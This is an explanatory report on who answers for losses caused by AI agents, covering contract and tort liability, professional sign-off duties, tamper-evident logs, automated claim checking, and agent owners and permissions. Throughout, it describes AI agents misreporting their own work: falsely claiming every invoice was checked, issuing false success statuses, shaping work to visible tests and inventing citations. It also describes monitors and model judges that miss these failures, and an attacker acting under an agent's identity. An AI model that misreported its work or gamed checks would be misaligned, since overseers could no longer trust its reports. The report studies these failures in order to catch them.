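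A disclaimer normally binds only those who agreed to it, so Alice's acceptance of Y's terms would not remove the claims of Z's customers. But IMDA notes that a disclaimer might affect whether a duty of care existed. Clear warnings can also help customers avoid harm. For example, "This agent may leave documents unopened; compare the two totals before paying" would be much more informative than a general statement about unexpected behaviour.

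### Fault or strict liability

If courts apply them well, a fault rule and strict liability both give a provider a reason to add a cheap check that works. They differ over who bears the losses that the check doesn't prevent. Suppose the $2 comparison would prevent 95% of the $90 expected loss. The customer would bear the remaining $4.50 a night under a fault rule, because nobody had been careless. Under strict liability, the provider would have to pay it and would probably include it in the price.

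Supporters of strict liability consider it fairer because the provider profits from the agent and chose to release something unpredictable. It also spares victims from arguing over which of several companies made a mistake, and encourages providers to look for safeguards that no court would yet expect of them. These benefits are important when outsiders cannot see the logs or the training data.

Opponents fear that unlimited liability would keep useful agents off the market, since one agent's mistake could cause financial losses in many places. They add that users would have less reason to be careful if someone else always paid. Some of IMDA's members also objected that strict liability treats companies that invest in safety the same as those that do not. That is only partly true, because a safer product should cause fewer accidents and so cost its provider less. A court could also reduce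 compensation when the user's carelessness contributed to the loss, as the EU directive allows.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI is mostly similar to ordinary products, and that existing law needs adjusting more than replacing. For instance, uncertainty about causation already arises in medical cases, where it can be hard to tell whether better treatment would have saved a patient. Herbosch also notes that some victims choose to use AI while others have no say, such as a patient who does not know a hospital is using it.

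That difference seems a good reason to treat the two groups differently. Strict liability to the identity theft victims in IMDA's example, who never chose the agent and could not have supervised it, is easier to defend than strict liability to a business that chose an agent, let it make payments and could have checked its work for $2 a night. But this argument is weaker if the provider supplied no usable log, or gave a small customer no realistic way to know that it needed one.

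### Proposed laws and a lawsuit

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. The directive would have made evidence easier to obtain and sometimes let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid new calls for legislation. The withdrawal matters more than the new product rules to a business that has lost only money, because those rules do not cover its claim.

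In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Neither is law, and both focus on third parties, so they might help Z's customers more than a company that lost money through its own agent.

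California's case against OpenAI could test the argument about foreseeable unpredictability sooner. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew that its models behaved unpredictably and tested them without proper oversight. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so even if it wins, the case would not decide when a private victim can recover for negligence.

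### Who bears the $18,000

In the invoice example, the system provider is the company's most promising target. If the contract promised that the agent would check every invoice, the provider has broken it, but with a cap of twelve months' fees the company would recover at most $1,200. In the United States, the economic loss rule would probably block an ordinary negligence claim. If the company got past that rule, the provider could argue that the company was also careless, because it let the agent pay large bills and did not compare the log with the invoice list. A court that put 60% of the blame on the company would reduce the award to $7,200, and the cap might reduce it further.

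Evidence that the provider lied about the agent's reliability would help the company more, because the company could then sue for fraud if it had relied on the lie.

The company is less likely to recover its loss from the model developer. It has no contract with the developer, has suffered no injury or property damage, and may never have dealt with the developer. The developer could also argue that it did not know its model would pay invoices, and that the provider was better placed to add a check.

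The office manager will probably not have to pay. Employees generally owe their employer reasonable care, but the manager had no real chance to review the invoices, and employers rarely sue staff over ordinary mistakes. The outside accountant signed the accounts after the payment, so the signature did not cause the original loss. Whether the accountant met their professional duties is a separate question.

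The company will therefore probably bear at least $16,800 of the loss itself, unless it has insurance or can prove fraud. If a bookkeeping firm had run the agent for a client, the client would have a much better claim, because it had paid the firm to look after its accounts. But if the firm had bought the agent on the same terms, it might have to pay its client $18,000 and recover only $1,200 from the provider.

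## Professional duties of people who sign off an agent's work

The outside accountant in the invoice example signed accounts that rely partly on the agent's work. The accountant did not cause the $18,000 loss, but a professional body could discipline them for signing without enough checking, even if they owe nobody any money. Lawyers, auditors and software engineers now regularly sign off work that AI helped to produce, and their rules differ in how much they must check first.

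### What a signature vouches for

A professional who signs off a piece of work personally vouches for it, even if someone else did it. In 1981, two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on some connections. An engineering firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without doing the calculation that would have exposed the problem. Its engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Two of them still lost their Missouri licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in *Duncan v Missouri Board for Architects* (1988).

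What exactly the signer vouches for depends on the profession:

| Who signs | What the signature vouches for | Who can punish a careless signer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, on a document for a US federal court | After a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes that the arguments and facts have support | The court and the lawyer's professional regulator |
| Auditor, on a company's accounts | The auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts contain no errors big enough to mislead their readers | The audit regulator |
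| Contributor, on a change to the Linux kernel | The contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence | The project, by refusing the code |
| Engineer, on a change to an employer's software | Whatever the employer's rules specify | The employer |

Professionals who sign off an agent's work have three duties that people easily confuse. The duty to do the work requires them to use their own judgment, for example in deciding what to advise a client. The duty to supervise requires them to choose suitable help, give clear instructions and check the results in proportion to the risk. The duty to certify only what they have checked applies to the signed statement. Someone who supervised an agent well would still break this duty by writing "I tested all 240 invoices" after testing 20.

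The accountant in the invoice example had a duty not to vouch for more than they had checked, though they had no duty to supervise the agent, which worked for the company.

### Tool, junior or outside contractor

Professionals have long answered for work they did with a tool, gave to a junior colleague or bought from an outside firm. Comparing an AI agent to each of the three suggests a different way to supervise it.

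If the agent is a tool, like a spreadsheet, the professional who signs off its work should learn its limits, test it before relying on it and treat its output as their own. But an agent can be less consistent than a spreadsheet: it may open every invoice one night and skip 50 the next.

A professional who treats an agent as a junior colleague should read its work closely at first and less closely as it proves reliable. This approach suits the varied mistakes that agents make. However, a provider can replace the model inside an agent overnight, and the new one may not be as reliable as the old. Unlike an agent, a junior also has a career to protect, which is a reason to admit to unfinished work.

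Treating an AI agent like a contractor would justify the least checking. An architect can often rely on a surveyor's measurements because the surveyor is qualified, has professional duties and may have to pay for mistakes. An agent has no duties and no money, and its provider may have disclaimed most of the liability. It therefore seems safest to test the agent as if it were a tool and review its work as if it came from a new junior colleague.

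The American Bar Association (ABA) uses elements of all three. Its model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, include a rule on supervising nonlawyers. In 2012, the ABA changed the wording of the rule's title from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" so that it more clearly covered outside services as well as staff. ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024), on generative AI, applies this rule together with the lawyer's duty of competence. The opinion does not allow lawyers to leave decisions that need professional judgment to AI alone. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

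### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have been much stricter about citations. The leading English decision, the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), requires lawyers who use AI for legal research to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research someone else did with AI. The court compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for information from an internet search.

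In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister signed a document citing five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI tools for the research, but later said that AI summaries in ordinary search results might have contributed. The first judge could not determine whether the barrister had used AI, but this made little difference because the barrister had signed the document without caring whether the cases existed. The judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had hired them to pay £2,000 each. The High Court later found enough evidence to consider proceedings for contempt of court, but chose not to start them.

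The law centre relied on specialist barristers and did not check their citations. The first judge nevertheless held the whole legal team, including the solicitors, responsible for the document. If a solicitor cannot rely blindly on a barrister, who also has a duty to the court, it is hard to see how a lawyer could rely blindly on software, which has no such duty. The High Court did not blame the law centre's paralegal, who had referred every problem to the supervising solicitor or the barrister and followed the solicitor's instructions.

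American courts take a similar approach. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief that one lawyer had signed. It found that the lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of the brief, had not verified it, and had then given evasive answers about it. It fined the lawyer $2,500. The court also observed that AI now often attributes false quotations to real cases, and that these quotations are harder to spot than invented cases. To catch a false quotation, a lawyer has to open the case and look for the passage.

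The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each in March 2026 over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court did not expressly find that they had used AI. It objected to any citation, "however generated", that a lawyer had not personally read and verified. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the court repeated in April that the duty to verify applies whatever tools a lawyer uses.

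Lawyers can realistically be required to check every citation because each one takes only a few minutes. The law firm Kegler Brown quotes the Seventh Circuit's remark that checking citations is "easier now than ever". Requiring lawyers to check every summary would make AI nearly useless for summarising thousands of contracts. Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate does not necessarily have to read all the rest.

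That approach could fail with an agent that skips work only when there is a lot of it. In the OverclaimBench research on skipped files, smaller and simpler folders did not reliably produce the problem. An agent might summarise 20 contracts perfectly in a test and then leave half of a 500-contract folder unopened, so a useful test would need to be about as long and dull as the real job.

### Auditors and tested tools

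Auditors today rarely check every transaction. An audit aims for "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance in March 2026 on audit firms' use of generative AI and AI agents. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the firm and the partner in charge of the audit "retain full responsibility for audit quality". Auditors cannot blame failures on the AI, the FRC's Mark Babington said in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

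The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) leaves the amount of human review to professional judgment. The amount needed depends on how much risk remains after the firm has designed and tested the tool and trained its staff, and on how much damage an unnoticed error could do. If auditors write their own instructions for the AI, for example, the firm's central tests are less informative about how it will perform, so more review may be necessary.

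The guidance gives two invented examples with very different amounts of checking. In one, an AI tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, but an auditor still reads all the minutes. The audit firm considered whether a more complex tool could make this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

In the other, a tool reads a company's contracts and scores each for the risk that the company has misreported its revenue. Auditors then test the high-scoring contracts in detail. They consider whether the overall selection fits what they know about the company, but nobody checks each contract's score. The firm therefore has to assume that the tool works about as well in real audits as it did in testing.

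The second approach saves far more time, but if the tool wrongly gives a contract a low score, perhaps nobody will look at it. A wrongly high score only wastes some of the auditors' effort. The guidance tells auditors to watch for signs of wrongly low scores and assumes that they may also test revenue in other ways. The tool in the example follows a fixed sequence of steps that people designed, so the example is a weaker guide to agents that plan their own work.

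### Software engineers without a licence

Most software engineers do not need a licence, so no regulator can stop a careless one from working. Under the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, members should evaluate systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. The ACM's heaviest penalty for ignoring the code is loss of membership. A code that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted in 1999 is more specific about signing off. Under that code, engineers may approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests.

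Open-source projects have more power than the ACM because they decide which code to accept. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding it. A human must review all the AI-generated code, add the line and take full responsibility for the change.

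The line certifies only that the contributor has the right to submit the code, not that the code works. The duty to review comes from the policy and from the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, under which contributors should understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers, the people who decide what to accept, can reject a change without detailed review if its contributor cannot do this. Asking a few questions is a quick way to find out whether someone has read their own submission, although a contributor could get an AI to answer them.

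The kernel's policy also requires an AI assistant that fixes a fault to state if it could not build or test the fix, and to leave a human to send the result. The version released with Linux 7.0 also asked contributors to name the AI tool and model they had used, according to the Linux kernel documentation. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for a written policy, did not commit to enforcing it. The policy probably depends on maintainers noticing when someone has ignored it.

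Companies can also require a second signature. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that a senior Amazon executive had told staff about such a rule after several failures of the company's shopping website. Senior engineers would reportedly have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the failures involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

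Other evidence suggests that Amazon did tighten its checks in some way. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents in which Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of its shop. After a separate interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", though it blamed that incident on misconfigured permissions, not AI.

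Experienced reviewers may well catch more, as advanced programmers did in Dissanayake and colleagues' small experiment. But senior engineers would need time for the extra reviews, and Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October. Reviewers would also have to look beyond the code. To prevent the failure Amazon described, a reviewer would have had to ask where the engineer's advice came from.

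### Whether signing makes people check

Critics of sign-off rules can argue that a signature without real checking adds no information about whether the work is right. It may also turn the signer into a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. The Fifth Circuit cited a database with 239 cases, by February 2026, of American lawyers submitting material invented by AI to courts. All these lawyers were already responsible for what they filed, yet the court thought the problem was getting worse.

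The same court had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text, but decided that existing rules were sufficient. An extra certificate might have reminded some lawyers to check, but a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases could easily sign the certificate without checking the text.

One argument for requiring a signature is that it gives someone a personal reason to check. After the *Ayinde* case, the head of the law centre told colleagues to check every citation from every barrister. The 239 cases do not prove that sanctions fail, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown and nobody has counted the lawyers who checked their briefs for fear of a fine.

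The incentive to check depends partly on the size of the penalty. Suppose that checking a brief takes $600 worth of a lawyer's time, and that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented citation that the court notices. A $2,500 fine would cost an average of $125 per unchecked brief, so it would be cheaper not to check. A $15,000 fine would cost an average of $750, so it would be cheaper to check. Lawyers also risk their reputations and licences, which probably matter more to most of them than the fine.

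Penalizing signers does not help if they cannot check the work. An employee who has ten minutes to approve a week of an agent's work can only refuse or sign without checking properly, and they may lose their job if they refuse. Sign-off rules therefore make more sense for an audit partner, who can order more tests or decline to sign, than for an office manager whose employer has only added a box to tick.

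### What the accountant must check before signing

The accountant's duty in the invoice example depends first on what the company hired them to do. In the United States, an accountant can prepare a "compilation", which presents the company's own figures as financial statements. The accountant does not have to verify the figures, and says in the report that it gives no assurance about them. But the accountant cannot ignore an obvious problem, such as two identical $18,000 payments on the same page. In a "review", the accountant also asks questions and looks for figures that look unusual. Only an audit requires the accountant to gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance.

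An audit is the hardest case, because nobody could recheck everything the agent did. At 240 invoices a night, it would process 87,600 in a year, and checking them at two minutes each would take 2,920 hours, well over a year's full-time work. A random sample would not help much either. If the agent skipped 50 invoices on one night, a sample of 100 from the whole year would have about a 6% chance of including any of them.

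Auditing standards require auditors to consider whether information from the company, including its agent's work report, is accurate and complete enough for their purpose. The FRC's guidance covers auditors' own AI tools, so it applies to a client's agent only by analogy. But it still makes sense to follow its approach of putting the most effort where an unnoticed error would do the most damage.

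For the invoices, the accountant could:

- compare the number of invoices received with the number the agent opened, for every night of the year
- search all the payments for the same supplier and the same amount
- examine every unusually large payment individually
- follow a small sample of invoices from the bill to the bank statement, to see whether "reconciled" meant anything
- ask who at the company checks the agent's reports, and do more testing if the answer is nobody.

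A computer could do the first two checks in minutes. The first would reveal the 50 unopened invoices, and the second would find the duplicate even if the company had not kept a log.

The accountant would not have to find every mistake. Auditors often start by treating errors above about 5% of a company's annual profit as material. If the company's profit were $300,000, the threshold would be $15,000, and the $18,000 duplicate would matter. If its profit were $1 million, the threshold would be $50,000, and a competent auditor might never find the duplicate. The $900 late fee would be too small to matter in either case.

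The accounts might still show the correct profit, because the company did lose $18,000 and recording the second payment as an ordinary purchase would only put that loss under the wrong heading. The accountant who signs vouches for the accounts, which can be roughly right even when the agent's report is false.

The accountant would still have failed in their duty if they had accepted "All 240 invoices checked and reconciled" as audit evidence without testing it. An auditor would not accept a clerk's note saying the same thing, and the agent's message deserves no more trust. The threat of discipline could help here, because the useful checks take little effort and the accountant is free to refuse to sign.

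However, the money was already gone when the accountant arrived, so proper checks could have uncovered the loss but not prevented it. They could also have shown that nobody was comparing the agent's reports with the log, a weakness an auditor should report to the company's owners or directors. If an earlier audit had raised it, the company might have started comparing them before the duplicate bill arrived.

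## Records and checks that do not rely on the agent's own account

Evidence about a piece of work should not come only from whoever did it. The accountant could discover the unopened invoices because ordinary software had recorded which ones the agent opened.

In a well-run office, the person who pays the bills does not also compare the payments with the bank statement, because someone who did both could hide a theft or overlook the same mistake twice. Bookkeepers call this the separation of duties. The invoice agent did both jobs and wrote the only account of them that anyone read. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE that witnesses marked with their own seals. Figuera argues that a record is credible when its writer was present but independent of the person acting.

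Some evidence suggests that an independent check matters for agents too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined simulated customer service work. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. Such claims made up 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. But telecom was the only area with such a check, and its tasks differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

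### What a log must contain

Ojewale (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describes an audit trail as a record from which an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. A list of tool names is not enough for that. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that shows an agent consulted a database but not what it asked or what came back. For the invoice agent, a usable log would contain at least the following:

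| What to record | Example | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task, and within what limits | The office manager's instructions and any spending limit | Could the agent agree to a late fee? |
| The model, its version and its standing instructions | The exact version that ran that night | Did the provider change the model just before the trouble began? |
| Each action and its inputs, in order | Opened invoice 117, then searched for its payment | Which invoices did the agent never open? |
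| The result, including errors and refusals | One payment found, for the same amount | Did the search find anything? |
| The state afterwards | The bank balance and the list of unpaid bills | Did the money leave the account? |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Nian et al., 2026) points out that harm often comes from a sequence of actions, so their order matters. In its hypothetical example, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email. If the log contains only those two actions, an auditor cannot tell that a rule blocked the agent's first draft and a person approved the second.

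Even a long log can lack the one field needed to answer a question about an agent's work. For example, if a company requires approval for payments above $10,000 but its log doesn't record approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logging that users can inspect, and that deployers adapt it to their own work and protect the records. It also recommends logging the model's written reasoning. This reasoning can suggest where to look, but the model writes it, so it is part of the agent's own account and not independent evidence.

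### Keeping the log trustworthy

Software other than the agent must write the log, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. The third adds a hash to each entry, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry breaks the chain of codes after it. At the highest level, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

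This protection can add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checked each tool call against a set of rules and wrote signed, chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. Yet few researchers seem to include this protection in their systems. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering.

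A signature protects what the software recorded but cannot supply what the software left out. If the invoice company sued its system provider, it might also have to rely on a log that the provider kept. Figuera proposes that the service on the receiving end sign a receipt instead. The bank would sign one for each payment, and the email host one for the message about the late fee. Services have little reason to issue such receipts yet. Receipts also can help identify work the agent never did only if someone has a separate list of what it should have done.

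The log must also last long enough to be useful. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, which would be too short here because the accountant may arrive a year after the double payment, and a lawsuit may follow even later. A sensible rule would be to keep the log for as long as the invoices.

### Checking the invoice report step by step

Someone who has the log can check a work report in four steps.

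1. **Split the report into claims that could be true or false separately.** "All 240 invoices checked and reconciled" means that there were 240 invoices, that the agent checked every one, and that they agreed with the payments. A reader would also take "reconciled" to mean that the company had paid no bill twice.
2. **Link each claim to the log entries that should exist if it is true.** A claim about an action needs an entry for that action. A claim about a result, such as "all tests pass", needs an entry for the action that verified the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported creating a pull request when its log contained only commands for inspecting earlier work. A claim that the agent left something alone needs the reverse, a log with no entry that touches it.
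3. **Test the final state directly.** For payments, this means looking at the bank statement.
4. **Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.** Unresolved claims should stay visible, so that nobody mistakes them for confirmed ones.

Suppose the log contains successful payment searches for 185 of the 190 invoices the agent opened. The check would then produce these results:

| Claim | Log | Direct test | Result |
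|---|---|---|---|
| There were 240 invoices | 240 arrivals | Count the files received: 240 | Supported |
| The agent checked them all | 190 opened | None needed | Contradicted |
| The 190 it opened agreed with the payments | Matching payments found for 185 | Compare the other five with the bank statement | Supported for 185; five unresolved until someone compares them |
| The company paid no bill twice | No entry that settles it | Search the bank statement for repeated suppliers and amounts: two payments of $18,000 | Contradicted |

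If the company held payments until the check finished, the search for repeated amounts could compare new bills with those already paid and catch the duplicate before it was paid.

These steps start from the report, so they miss anything the agent left out of it. The checker should also list every payment, deletion and outgoing email in the log and look for each one in the report. That would expose the email about the $900 fee.

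If more invoices arrive after a company runs a check, it needs to run the check again. Checks can also go wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites research on 1,960 software projects in which developers reran 3.2% of their automatic builds and tests. Of those reruns, 67.73% gave a different outcome for the same code. Jarmak recommends recording "indeterminate" when there is no proof that a check ran on the right version, and repeating the check instead of rejecting the work.

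The agent should make the same distinctions in its report. Yang and colleagues suggest that if an agent has tested a plug-in only with a stand-in for the real service, it should name that test and say that it has not checked whether the plug-in starts with the real service. The invoice agent could have written, "I matched 185 of the 240 invoices to payments. I opened five others but did not match them, and I did not open the remaining 50."

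### Software that links claims to evidence

Making these links by hand for every report would take too long, so several research groups have tried to automate them. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a program that runs beside a coding agent, copies its session records and draws a diagram connecting each claim to actions, files and checks. In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run. The diagram separated the tests of the original function from a later test of a repair, so a reviewer could see what each had covered.

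A language model draws these links and may get them wrong, so LEDGER keeps the original records available. Kim and colleagues present two demonstrations but do not measure how often the links are right. Getting them right is difficult partly because something can influence an agent without supporting its conclusion. Wang and colleagues note that a false item in an agent's memory may cause it to act but is not evidence for anything.

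Another approach is to have the model cite its evidence as it writes. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to link every sentence of its answer to a tool result and to state whether the sentence was a quotation, summary or inference from that result. During the final stage of training, an answer received no reward unless it was correct and every link passed a check. On 2,550 test questions about images, this stage raised the accuracy of the links from 77.5% to 93.6%. But only 78.2% of the answers were correct, so a well-sourced answer can still be wrong.

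Numbers are especially easy to misuse even when they can be traced to a source. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about company filings. One question was how many shares the Point72 investment group held in a games company. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, a figure that appears in the filings but covers only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. Depending on the agent, between 67.5% and 81.8% of failing claims were errors of this kind, in which the agent copied a number or did the arithmetic correctly but applied the result to the wrong thing. A program that only checked whether the invoice agent's figures appeared somewhere in the accounts would miss a payment credited to the wrong supplier.

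The same study shows why the checking software needs testing too. Before the researchers corrected their scoring program, it accepted 70.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's claims as describing the right thing. After the correction, it accepted 93.8%, although the model's answers had not changed.

Any such system should store the claim, the evidence and the verdict separately, as *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends. The office manager could then withdraw the claim "All 240 invoices checked" and still have a record that the agent made it.

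### Status fields and hidden tests

Software can read a structured status field more easily than a paragraph, but if the agent fills in the field, it is still the agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined agents that had to write "success" or "fail" when they finished. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success". Agents with the other two designs wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed attempts for which they gave a status. Fields are still worth having, because fixed forms and a line for reporting failed lookups reduced false claims in the experiments described earlier. They are safest when ordinary software, rather than the agent, fills in whatever it can count.

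Tests that the agent cannot see provide stronger evidence than tests it can see. In *Building to the Test*, agents that could see the tests shaped their work to them, so a good score on visible tests may be weak evidence of how well an agent did the rest of the job. Jarmak reports on 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks by four models. One model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its attempts.

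The invoice company could run a hidden test by adding a few fake duplicate bills, with payment blocked, and seeing whether the agent noticed them. This would test whether the agent compares the figures after opening a bill, which the count of opened invoices cannot show. The company would have to change the test regularly, and would learn little about kinds of error it had not thought to plant.

### Asking a second model to check

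A second model can read reports that have no fixed format, split them into claims and search a long log for the relevant entries. FaithDetector, which works roughly this way, caught about 87% of unfaithful claims. But a model that just reads a session and decides whether the agent succeeded can do much worse.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five models as judges of the customer service sessions, with several sets of instructions. It scored each judge on how well it separated false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even when given a full specification of the task. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score, 0.640, when the researchers removed the agent's final message, but scored 0.576 when they left it in.

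A much simpler program, trained on word patterns in labelled sessions, scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of sessions for review, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the program's alarms were false, and it did worse when the researchers moved it between airline and retail work. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. How people use them probably matters too, because FaithDetector has to find evidence for each claim, whereas these judges gave one verdict on a whole session.

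Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 13% of unfaithful claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same claim about 1.7% of the time (0.13 × 0.13). If they tend to miss the same claims, the figure could stay as high as 13%. The five judges all erred in the same direction, recognising failures more readily when the agent admitted them than when it claimed success. A vote among them would therefore mostly catch failures the agents had already reported.

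Models from one developer may share training data and tendencies, so choosing a checker from a different developer may help. But Jarmak argues that putting the same question to another model adds little. A second check should be able to detect a failure that the first cannot. For the invoices, searching the bank statement would add more than asking a third model to review the report.

### What logs cannot settle

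A complete log would show that the agent agreed to the $900 fee, when it agreed and what the supplier had written. Someone who knows the business still has to judge whether agreeing was sensible. For example, $900 might have been a bargain if the supplier was about to stop deliveries.

Full logs are also too long for people to read routinely, since the invoice agent would produce several hundred entries a night. Software can reduce these to a short list of mismatches, but then the reviewer depends on whoever decided what counts as a mismatch. Occasionally reading a random stretch of the original log is a reasonable precaution.

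A more detailed log can do more harm if it leaks. The invoice log might hold bank details, prices and private emails, and coding logs can contain passwords. SWE-chat used software to remove personal information and login credentials from its sessions before their release. But removing details can also remove evidence, because nobody can confirm that a payment went to the right account if the log no longer contains the account number.

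Figuera records a hash of each action's contents instead of the contents themselves, and encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. If the company kept an invoice, it could later use the hash to confirm that it was the one the agent had opened. A simpler arrangement may be enough for a small company, which could keep the full log, let very few people open it, and give the office manager only the list of mismatches each morning.

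## Owners, limits and insurance for deployed agents

An office manager can act on a list of mismatches only with the power to hold a payment or switch the agent off. Most proposals for making someone answer for an agent therefore start before it does any work. They call for the organisation to name a responsible person and limit what the agent can do. They would also help outsiders trace an agent to its owner and make victims more likely to collect compensation.

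Two official documents cover the internal measures in detail. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is Singapore's advice to organisations, and version 1.5 draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced the document on 1 May.

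### A named owner for each agent

Here, an agent's owner is the person in the organisation who must explain what it did. New Business recommends deciding who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it before connecting it to real systems. It adds that these people need the power and an incentive to step in.

IMDA is less strict. It recommends a central register of agents, but lets an organisation link an agent to a department, or even to a supervising agent, instead of a person. A department is a poor substitute because each member can assume a colleague is watching.

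In one of the framework's case studies, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A technology risk team advises on controls, an internal development team builds and monitors the software, and the staff who use the drafts must check them. Although these groups share the work, a "use case owner" remains accountable for the whole application, including whether people are actually overseeing it.

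Banking offers a precedent for holding named people to account. Under British rules introduced in 2016, banks must assign important responsibilities to individual senior managers, whom regulators can punish for failing to take reasonable steps. In 2018, the bank TSB moved to a new computer system and many customers lost access to their accounts. A regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure a supplier was ready. Relying on an agent's report of its own work is much like relying on a supplier's untested assurance.

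The main objection is that a named owner can become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Abarca was a senior executive with staff and a budget, while an office manager named in a register has neither. A fair test is whether the owner can stop the agent, change its permissions and pay for more checking without asking anyone else.

IMDA also suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond to requests. A reviewer who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them. But a low rejection rate could mean the agent makes few mistakes, so an organisation would need to plant some errors to tell the difference.

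### Permissions no wider than the task

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a hypothetical procurement agent to show the danger of ignoring this principle. The agent's company gives it broad access to payments, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity.

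The agencies recommend credentials that expire, a permission check for each request, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. IMDA adds that a person should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It also prefers technical limits, such as blocking a tool, to written instructions, which an agent may ignore.

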